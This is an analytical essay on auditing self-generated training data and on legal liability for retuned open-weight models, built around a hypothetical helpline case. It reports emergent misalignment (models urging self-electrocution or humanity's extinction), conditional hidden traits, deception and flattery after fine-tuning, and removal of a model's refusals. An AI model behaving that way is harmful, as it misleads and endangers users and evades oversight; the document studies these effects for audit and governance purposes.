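Reading the data can mislead even an auditor who finds something wrong with it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised some users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An expert reading the code would have spotted the flaws, but would probably have predicted only that the model would write insecure code.

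Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of twelve open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

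Other researchers have found it in smaller models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, training eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. For each behaviour, they calculated

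$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A model that goes from deceiving in 50% of answers to 65% scores 0.3, because it has used up 30% of the room it had to get worse. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B, with no clear link to size. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's near-zero score may reflect its unusual design, since the adapters could reach only part of the network. When the team trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the scores were close to zero, so the answers did the damage and not the subject.

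Two of the datasets, invented facts and flattery, are especially relevant to self-made data because a judge that rewards fluent answers could let some of each into the data. Training on invented facts produced an average shift of 0.31, and training on flattery 0.33, both more than twice the figure for bad financial advice. But those two datasets were designed to teach bad behaviour, whereas most self-made answers are probably fine, and nobody has shown that SAO causes emergent misalignment.

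Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. The evidence about behaviour is clearer. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on individually innocuous examples caused emergent misalignment. In the number-list experiments, traits also passed through data that a script had filtered to leave only numbers. An auditor therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe just because it passed a filter.

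### What content audits can catch

Content audits are still worth doing because they can find dangerous instructions, private information, false statements and repetition, all of which a modifier would want to remove anyway.

Software can also find some signals that people can't see. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that would make the starting model most likely to produce a given dataset. They first optimise a string of numbers that acts as a prompt, then have the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best fit the data. They ran this 20 times on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 runs. A commercial language model that was given examples from the data and proposed prompts got none of the 20 right.

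The method also worked on preference pairs that the team selected from a real dataset to encourage flattery or misalignment. That makes it promising for self-synthetic pipelines, which produce the same kind of data. Its main weakness is that Hu and colleagues tested it on simple, deliberately introduced traits. A preference that a judge picked up during its original training might be harder to describe in a sentence.

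If the modifier has deleted the data, an auditor may still be able to examine the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait from the student's adapter alone, by comparing it with directions for particular words in the starting model. Like the prompt search, this method requires access to the starting model, so the auditor has to know which one the modifier used.

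### What behavioural tests miss

Testing the finished model avoids the need to predict the data's effects, but a test can miss changes it wasn't designed to measure. The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues compared it with their own larger set of tests. Models trained on one of the mathematics datasets scored 0.00 on the eight questions, even though the larger set showed a shift of 0.31 in deception. Models trained on insecure code also scored 0.00, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

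Results on the eight questions tracked the overall amount of change well but were poor at showing what kind of change had occurred. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. AI judges scored both the eight questions and the larger set, so even the larger set could be missing things.

Some traits also appear only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues' student looked normal unless a prompt contained a woman's name. The fondness for wolves mostly disappeared without the usual system prompt. Attempts to fix a model can create the same problem, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). It cites work in which three common fixes reduced misalignment, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

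### Knowing the source doesn't tell you the quality

If neither the data nor the tests can show what a model will learn, people might instead judge synthetic data by its source and accept anything written by a trusted model. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested whether software can identify a text's source and whether knowing the source helps someone choose good training data.

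A classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% after a rewrite in a different style. It could still tell machine text from the human comparison text almost perfectly. The classifier could therefore reveal that a dataset is synthetic, but anyone who rewrote the text could easily hide which model produced it.

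For the second question, Armstrong had a small Qwen model write 160 passages, train on 80 of them and repeat the process three times. Armstrong tried choosing the 80 with the source classifier, choosing those that were easiest for a separate model to predict, and choosing at random. Fewer than half of the passages chosen by the first two methods were the same. With all three methods, the model got worse at predicting human-written text at nearly the same rate, by 7.37 points per round with the classifier, 7.54 with the easiest passages to predict and 7.39 with random selection.

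The difference between the two rules could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.746), but the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.5 points per round or more. It was also a rather artificial test of source information, because the same model had written all the passages and the rule favoured those the classifier was least sure about. Armstrong is still right to conclude, more narrowly, that accurately identifying where data came from doesn't establish that it is good to train on.

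### Choosing an audit

| Object of audit | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the examples | Does the data contain harmful material, errors or a visible slant? | Hidden signals, and effects on unrelated subjects |
| Process that made them | Which model wrote and judged the data, and what did people tell it to prefer? | Preferences the model already had, and whether the data is fit for use |
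| Behaviour of the trained model | Has the model changed in the ways the tests measure? | Untested subjects and conditions, and the cause of any change |

A bank choosing a model for its customer helpline mainly needs behavioural tests, run with the system prompt it plans to use. A host that wants to remove datasets containing dangerous instructions has to check what the datasets contain. An investigator who finds that a model favours one political party needs to know how the model was trained, because test results can't show whether the modifier asked for that slant or the judge already had it.

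## Who is responsible for a modified model

An investigator who finds out how a model acquired a bad behavior must still decide who should be held responsible for it. In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a four-person software firm in Belgium downloads Gemma-2-9B-it and retunes it with a self-synthetic pipeline like SAO. The firm wants a more direct assistant, so it adds a line to the judge's template instructing it to prefer answers that don't hedge. The model writes and judges 60,000 pairs, which nobody reads. The firm sees the model's score on a chat benchmark rise and uploads the new model to Hugging Face under its own name.

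A chain of pool-supply shops builds a customer helpline on the model. A customer asks whether she can top up one kind of pool chlorine with another. The original Gemma would probably have told her never to mix them, but the judge treated such warnings as hedging in thousands of pairs. The retuned model tells her to go ahead, and the resulting gas puts her in hospital.

Responsibility here can mean accountability, a legal duty or liability. Accountability means having to explain a decision and answer for it. A legal duty is something the law requires in advance, such as publishing a document, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability means having to compensate someone for harm. The firm owes people an explanation even if no law requires one. The shop chain may have to pay the customer although it can't explain what went wrong. Google may owe regulators documents about Gemma that are unrelated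 to the customer's injury.

Long supply chains make all of this harder to settle, including accountability, as Casper and colleagues warned. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe people repeatedly altering and re-uploading the same model, with attribution becoming weaker each time. They add that a developer's safety evaluation covers only the version it tested, so the shop chain can learn little about the firm's version from Google's tests of Gemma.

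Legal duties become uncertain because statutes attach them to roles that don't match how people build AI products. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that unclear definitions of "model" and "system" make it hard to tell who has which obligations when a product combines several components.

Liability depends on showing what caused the harm, which can be difficult even when everyone behaves well. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one vendor improves its score for surgical risk. Another vendor's ward alarm relies on that score and may then perform worse, although nobody has changed the alarm. Self-generated training data makes the cause harder to show. Momha (2025), in *The Synthetic Mirror*, notes that explaining why a system trained on synthetic data failed requires understanding how that data differed from reality. In the pool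 case, the customer's lawyer also has no annotator to ask about the instructions.

### The one-third line in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the "provider" of a general-purpose model responsible for meeting its requirements. The provider is roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever did the fine-tuning becomes its provider.

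The European Commission (2025) tried to fill that gap with guidelines issued in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential to do harm on a very large scale). The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

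Google's technical report on Gemma 2 gives 8 trillion tokens for the nine-billion-parameter version. At six operations per parameter per token, training it took about

$$6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A third of that is 1.4 × 10²³. The firm's run, like SAO's, took about 10¹⁹, so it falls about 14,000 times below the line. At five dollars a run, the firm would have to spend around $70,000 on chips to reach it. Even then the answer might not be clear, because the guidelines don't settle whether a series of small modifications adds up, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by a law firm.

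Full fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters, $N$, unchanged, so if we count only the training itself, $N$ cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{6 N D_{\text{new}}}{6 N D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens used in training. In effect, a modifier meets the threshold by training on a third as much text as the original developer did. For Gemma that would be about 2.7 trillion tokens, while SAO's answers came to roughly 96 million. The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models.

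When a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original developer used, it substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The table applies these figures to the invented case and two real projects.

| Modification | Operations | Line that might apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's run on Gemma | 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²³, a third of Gemma's training | About 14,000 times below |
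| Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals | 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴, the substitute for a model with systemic risk | About 330 times below |
| Thomson 1.0 Small, built on Qwen | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²², the substitute for other models | About 5 times above |

The GLM figure is rough because it assumes that Anthropic's chips ran at the same rate as Thomson Reuters' for all 2,200 chip-hours. Thomson Reuters would be over the threshold only if it couldn't estimate how much computing went into Qwen and if Qwen had no systemic risk. In that case, a legal publisher that spent months retraining a model towards a human-rights constitution could become a provider, while someone who removed the refusals from the most cyber-capable open model would not.

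Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications fall below any threshold for significant change.

### What the line was meant to catch

The guidelines justify the one-third figure on the grounds that a very large modification probably uses a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary. If the original model had systemic risk, such a modification may also change that risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. These are sensible reasons for a rule about data and capability, but they have little to do with whether a model has become more partisan or less cautious.

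Compute is a poor measure of changes in a model's values. If the firm had changed a few words in the template, replacing the line about hedging with one telling the judge to prefer answers with safety warnings, the run would have used about the same amount of compute and might have made the model safer.

Compute is also only a rough guide to capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to reach frontier-level abilities while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model.

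The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and Orrick reads it as one criterion among possible others, so a regulator could argue that removing GLM-5.3's refusals changes its systemic risk, however little compute it took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this argument. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But even a broad reading wouldn't cover the firm, because its model is no more general or capable than Gemma and bad advice about chlorine isn't a systemic risk.

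There is still a good case for a high threshold. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, many of them made by altering other models. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, students and hobbyists would need copyright policies before they could share an experiment. According to the FAQ, the threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

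Lowering the threshold also wouldn't have helped the customer much. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk have to supply only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. A modifier's policy and summary would cover only the new data, so the firm might have disclosed little more than that Gemma generated that data.

The guidelines describe the criterion as "primarily forward-looking", and the Commission expects more modifiers to meet it as they use more computing. Projects like Thomson may do so. People who only want to change a model's values are less likely to, because the methods for doing that already work with little computing.

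### Who has the duty when the modifier doesn't

If the firm isn't a provider, Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether Google's duties extend to the firm's version. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider stays responsible unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name, which the firm did. Google therefore has a good argument that it isn't responsible for the firm's version, and the firm can point to the one-third threshold to argue that it isn't a provider, so possibly nobody has to update the documentation.

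Leaving the duty with Google wouldn't work well either, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines. That may suit a commercial licence between two companies, but a provider that releases open weights may not know who has downloaded the model. It could also lose the open-source exemption if its terms are too strict, since the European Commission accepts only limited restrictions, such as proportionate safety terms.

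Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If the accident happens before then, Google's duties for the original model won't have started.

Hugging Face's position is clearer. When a developer uploads a general-purpose model to someone else's repository, the guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider.

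The shop chain has built an AI system, which the Act regulates separately from the model inside it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the upstream provider keeps the model duties, while a company that builds a system on the model must obtain the documentation and take known limitations into account in its risk management. But the full risk-management rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and a swimming pool helpline isn't one. The chain's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

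That would change if the chain's personnel department used the same model to rank job applicants. Schnurr explains that a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose, without any technical change. In this part of the Act, duties depend on how a system is used, which is a better guide to possible harm than compute. But these duties still don't show whether someone upstream has changed the model's values.

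*Governance-as-Code* (2026) sensibly proposes that a deployer document the layers it controls, including fine-tuning and alignment data, but not the original training corpus. This works when the deployer did the fine-tuning. But in the pool case, the firm controlled the alignment data and the shop chain only downloaded the resulting model, so perhaps no one documented the layer that caused the accident.

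The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the initial provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The initial provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the amendments.

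The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It's hard to see how a four-person firm would sign an agreement with every company that downloads its model.

According to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, most high-risk obligations now won't start until December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products won't start until August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not change the one-third threshold. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph about codes of practice. In June 2026, according to Schnurr, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about the value chain and the substantial modification of high-risk systems.

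*Beyond Training* cites the researcher Kontosis, who holds that the Act leaves accountability for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved. That seems right for the pool case, because every party could comply fully and the customer would still have no compensation.

### Compensation for the customer

The customer would seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Gemma 2 came out too early for the new rules, but they can apply to the firm's 2027 version and the helpline.

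The shop chain might reply that the software worked and the information was wrong. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher KRONE-Verlag, the Court of Justice considered a column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such.

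A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software produces the advice itself. The customer could argue that a helpline for pool chemicals is unsafe if it encourages people to mix them. This argument seems stronger, but courts haven't yet had a chance to rule on it under the new directive.

This directive mainly holds manufacturers liable, so Gomes oversimplifies in writing that deployers of modified models bear product liability under it. The shop chain probably counts as a manufacturer, since it assembled the helpline and offers it under its own name. A company that only used another business's finished chatbot would have a better defence.

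The firm's liability depends partly on why it published the model. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploaded the same file would be exempt. A business that gives away a model to attract consulting clients is a harder case. If the firm is exempt, the shop chain is still liable for what it built into its product.

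If the exemption doesn't apply, the customer has two ways to reach the firm. She can argue that it made a defective component, or that it substantially modified Google's product outside Google's control, in which case the directive treats the firm as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee;
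- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk.

This test doesn't depend on compute, so a five-dollar run that removes warnings could meet it, while a $70,000 run that improves a model's Dutch might not. For physical safety, it is a much better test than the one-third line. But applying it requires knowing what the model was like before the modification. Schnurr notes a similar difficulty under the AI Act, where general-purpose systems lack an initial assessment to compare with.

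Google would argue that the defect didn't exist when it released Gemma, which is a recognised defence. Hugging Face only stored the file and is unlikely to count as a manufacturer. If both the shop chain and the firm are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can then argue over who bears the cost.

The directive also lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the customer has made a plausible case. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The most useful evidence would be the judge's template, with its line about hedging. If the firm has deleted the template and the 60,000 pairs, it has nothing to hand over. A court can still presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely.

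The directive covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on its own. The customer can therefore claim for the injury to her lungs, but she couldn't have claimed under this directive if the helpline had talked her into buying an overpriced pump. Many of the changes in values discussed so far would have effects that the directive doesn't cover. For example, a model that favours one party or treats some customers worse can do real damage without giving anyone a product liability claim.

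### The same case outside the EU

In the United States, none of the three main state laws on frontier AI would cover the firm. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 230 times what Gemma took. The total includes later fine-tuning, but the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing, so retuning a much larger open model wouldn't bring the firm under the law either. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold, and Illinois's SB 315 also focuses on large frontier developers.

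Google is large enough to be covered by these laws, but they wouldn't help the customer much. California's law is about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general enforces its penalties.

An American customer would have to rely on ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product, and the rules for these vary by state. Courts there haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against Character Technologies go ahead insofar as it concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

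China places more responsibility on whoever offers a service to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their services generate, and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. The shop chain would therefore have the main duties, regardless of who had altered the weights. The firm's position is less clear, because publishing a file for download isn't obviously a service to the public.

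### Where the burden should fall

Some people would hold the original developer mainly responsible, at least for changes it could have foreseen. Google has more money and expertise than the firm or the shop chain, and only Google can filter Gemma's pretraining data or test how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning before the model is released. Developers of open weights also know that someone will try to remove the safeguards, as happened with GLM-5.3.

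But a developer can know that people will alter its model and still not know what they will change. Google couldn't have predicted an instruction about hedging, or its effect on advice about chlorine, and it had no way to correct the firm's version afterwards. The guidelines give duties to those who make very large modifications, partly because changes in systemic risk are hard to foresee. The same reasoning applies to some very small modifications that affect a model's values. If developers had to pay for the harm from every careless retuning, many would stop releasing weights, which would hurt people who use them well. A developer could more reasonably answer for problems it knew about at release, such as a safeguard that failed in the developer's own tests.

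Holding the modifier responsible fits the pool case better. The firm chose the instruction, skipped safety testing and published the result. It never saw the harmful examples, but that is a poor excuse because it set up the process and decided not to look. If ignorance of the data were a defence, companies would have a reason to keep people from looking at it.

Holding the modifier responsible is difficult when they are anonymous, in another country or unable to pay. When a training run costs five dollars, someone with no assets worth suing for can do it. A strict rule would also cover students and hobbyists who share experiments without expecting anyone to use them in a service such as a helpline.

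A deployer is usually easier to find and has chosen to offer the model to the public. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the pool case, that may well be the shop chain. It knew that customers would ask about chlorine, and it might have found the problem by spending an afternoon asking test questions with the helpline's own system prompt.

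But tests only find problems in the areas they cover, and the shop chain had no way of knowing that it should test for missing warnings. A small deployer with full liability would depend on information that nobody upstream has to give it. Large companies could cope by buying closed models from suppliers that promise to cover their losses, which would put open models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their safety.

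For physical injuries, the deployer still seems the best party for the victim to seek compensation from, provided that the deployer can recover the money from a commercial modifier whose changes caused the harm. This arrangement gives the deployer a reason to ask what the modifier did, and to avoid models whose makers can't answer. The Product Liability Directive comes fairly close to it.

This arrangement would do much less about a political slant. If the firm had made Gemma favour one party and the shop chain's helpline had passed that on in a million conversations, no single customer would have an injury to sue over. The remedy would have to be a duty on the firm to disclose what it told the judge model to prefer, but the one-third threshold currently exempts the firm from even the AI Act's basic documentation requirements.

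## What a record of synthetic training data should contain

The Belgian firm's instruction about hedging was one line in the judge's template. If the pool-supply chain had seen that line, someone there might have thought to test the helpline's safety warnings. Seeing the 60,000 pairs would have helped the chain much less, because the problem was a pattern spread over thousands of ordinary-looking answers.

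The maker of a generated dataset has to explain the process that produced it and the assumptions behind that process. People who document a collected dataset mainly have to explain where the material came from and whether the people concerned agreed to its use, but a generated dataset may have no outside source and nobody to ask for consent.

In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue that anyone who discloses the provenance of synthetic data should also disclose its "ground-truth assumptions", the beliefs about reality used to generate it. Their example is a recruitment program that Amazon built. The program learned from past applicants' résumés, most of them men's, and marked down résumés that showed the applicant was a woman. If Amazon had tried to correct this by generating résumés of successful women, it would have had to assume what those résumés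 look like. A wrong assumption could have left the program unfair while making the dataset look complete.

Types of synthetic data differ in how much they depend on assumptions. Transformed data is collected data with some details altered, usually for privacy. Augmented data adds invented cases to collected ones. Simulated data comes almost entirely from assumptions, which works well when the rules are known, as in the board game Go.

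SAO's preference pairs are closest to simulated data, but no set of rules determines whether a friendly note to a neighbour is better than a firm one. Yin and colleagues assumed that Gemma's ranking could substitute for human preferences. "Ground truth" is an awkward term for what is partly a matter of taste, and Cofone and colleagues were mostly thinking of facts, such as who does well in a job. Their advice still applies, because people can dispute an assumption only if the modifier has written it down.

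### What the law already requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers of general-purpose models must publish under the AI Act. The form covers all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

In the part on synthetic data, the provider first states whether it used any. If it did, it ticks the type of data, such as text or images, and names the general-purpose models that generated the data, with links to their summaries. If it used a model that isn't on the market, it gives some information about that model instead. Any further detail is voluntary.

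This part of the form covers training on the outputs of "another AI model", which doesn't quite fit data that a model generates for its own training. A modifier might argue that training a model on its own answers involves no other model. That argument is probably wrong, because the starting model and the finished one have different weights and the form also covers the provider's own models. The Commission could easily clarify the wording.

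California's AB 2013 applies to more modifiers. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use, including through fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. It has no computing threshold and applies even if the developer charges nothing. The Belgian firm might therefore have a duty in California that it doesn't have in the EU, if a downloadable model file counts as a system or service available to Californians.

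Developers must post a summary covering at least twelve items on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, any cleaning of the data and how the data serves the system's purpose. The twelfth item is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The developer may also explain why it needed the synthetic data, but doesn't have to.

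The definition of synthetic data generation is another problem. It covers processes that use "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This describes artificial patient records well but fits SAO badly. SAO's personas are a kind of seed, but its questions and answers don't resemble them. Magpie used no seed data, so a developer using its method could say in good faith that it did not use synthetic data generation as defined.

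AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 despite a lawsuit from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on March 4 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

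xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's reply that transparency is an important governmental interest. The Knight Institute, which supports the law, argued in a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can find out about these systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28.

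Other developers have responded differently from xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are among those working to comply, according to the advocacy group CAIDP's page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The summaries are fairly general. Popular AI notes that an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

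Neither form would have helped the shop chain much. On the Commission's, the firm would name Gemma and tick the boxes for text and for less than a billion tokens. On California's, it would also report about 60,000 labelled pairs, and perhaps that it wanted a more direct assistant. If the firm had instead told the judge to prefer answers with safety warnings, the Commission's form would be identical, and California's would differ only if the firm had explained its purpose in enough detail.

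The Commission left out such details deliberately. The summary exists mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the Commission wanted to protect exactly how providers curate data and train models. Oddly, this means a provider has to disclose less about whose judgement it used if it replaces annotators with a commercially available model. If it pays people to label data, it has to describe that data in a narrative, but if it uses the model as the judge, it only has to name the model.

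### What researchers propose to add

The newer proposals build on years of work documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues (2021), is a widely used list of questions about why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. Several questions concern consent. Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time.

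Developers can also keep some of these records in formats that software can read. SPDX began as a format for listing software components and their licences, and version 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and structure and has an extension for responsible AI. Developers can use the general fields in either format to describe how they generated data, and Croissant's extension has a field for automatic annotation tools. The 2024 versions of both formats lacked dedicated fields for a judge's template or criteria.

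Momha proposes that standards for synthetic data require developers to identify who generated it, with which models and from what source data. Developers would also have to state the generator's built-in assumptions, the uses for which the data is unsuitable, any quality and bias test results, and the dataset's version. Without this documentation, Momha warns, synthetic data could become a form of "data laundering", in which nobody can connect a harmful result to the decision that caused it. The warning fits the pool case well, but the proposed list has no separate entry for the judge's instructions. Momha also reported in 2025 that no US state or federal law mentioned synthetic data, but California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, does mention it.

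Chang and Zhu take a more detailed approach in their audit of synthetic Japanese speech. They want a record to preserve every link in a chain:

$$z \to x \to m \to r \to b$$

Here $z$ is the source specification, $x$ a generated item, $m$ the exact list of items in a dataset, $r$ a training run and $b$ the behaviour of the resulting model. The record should distinguish a source that produced an item from one that someone attached to it afterwards.

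Their own records covered the later links well but the early ones poorly. They kept fixed versions of two datasets, with 221 and 313 clips, and could show that two training runs used the same 182 items. But they hadn't recorded which version of the speech software and code produced each clip, or assigned a version number to the prompt for one of their automated checks.

They also recommend recording who or what made each quality judgement. An automatic alert, a deliberately planted error and a human reviewer's correction mean different things, even if they all appear in a spreadsheet column called "quality". For SAO, a column called "preferred answer" should therefore specify that Gemma chose the answer.

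In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe software that NVIDIA uses to generate training data. They think it is worth keeping intermediate material such as the starting examples, the prompts, the scores and the examples that failed a check, because "synthetic data is selected, not merely generated". In one project, they generated 300,000 examples of database queries and kept 96,500. Someone who read only those 96,500 could not tell what the filters had removed, or whether they had removed more examples on some subjects than on others.

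Greco and colleagues aim for an "auditable recipe" with the templates, settings, model versions and thresholds. They don't expect anyone to regenerate a dataset exactly, because outside services can change without notice. When a user publishes a dataset on Hugging Face, the team's software can upload a configuration file with it, which others can use to inspect and rerun the design. This is mostly meant to help developers find faults in their own pipelines, but an investigator could use the same file.

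Self-synthetic pipelines make it easier to document the model used. A modifier who runs a single open-weight model on its own machine can record exactly which version it used, and no outside company can change or withdraw that copy.

### A record for the SAO run

The table shows how a provenance record for the main Gemma run could look, using what Yin and colleagues disclosed in their paper.

| Field | Entry | Does the paper supply it? |
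|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma-2-9B-it, from Google; exact revision missing | Partly |
| Lineage | Models and data that Google used to train Gemma | No |
| Persona source | Random sample from Persona Hub, one prompt per persona; list of personas missing | Partly |
| Prompt template | "Guess a prompt that the following persona may ask you to do", with two notes on content and format | Yes, in full |
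| Responses | Two per prompt, from the same Gemma model | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6; random seeds and length limit missing | Partly |
| Judge | The same Gemma model; settings for judging missing | Partly |
| Judging criteria | Relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity | Yes, in full |
| Order of the two answers | Whether the judge saw them in both orders | No |
| Ground-truth assumption | Gemma's ranking simulates human preferences | Yes, in passing |
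| Filtering | What the team removed, and why | No |
| Dataset | 60,000 pairs, with one abridged example | Partly |
| Dataset hash | A short code that identifies the exact file | No |
| Training settings | SimPO, $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$, one pass, batches of 128, learning rate of $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| Code | Publicly released; version used for this run missing | Partly |
| Tests of quality before and after | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Open LLM Leaderboard | Yes |
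| Tests of refusals and political or moral leanings before and after | None reported | No |
| Known limits | Self-made data may lead to inaccuracies | Yes |

This is a fairly good record, given that nobody required the paper to include one. The code may supply some of the missing fields. The paper also includes the two texts an outsider would most want to see, the templates for writing prompts and for judging answers. The Belgian firm's version would have looked almost the same. The most obvious difference would have been the line about hedging.

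The filtering entry matters because the way a modifier handles failures changes the data. Gemma refused some personas, and the judge might sometimes have failed to give its ranking in the required format. A modifier could keep these cases, drop them or try again. If the modifier dropped the personas that Gemma refused, the record should list them.

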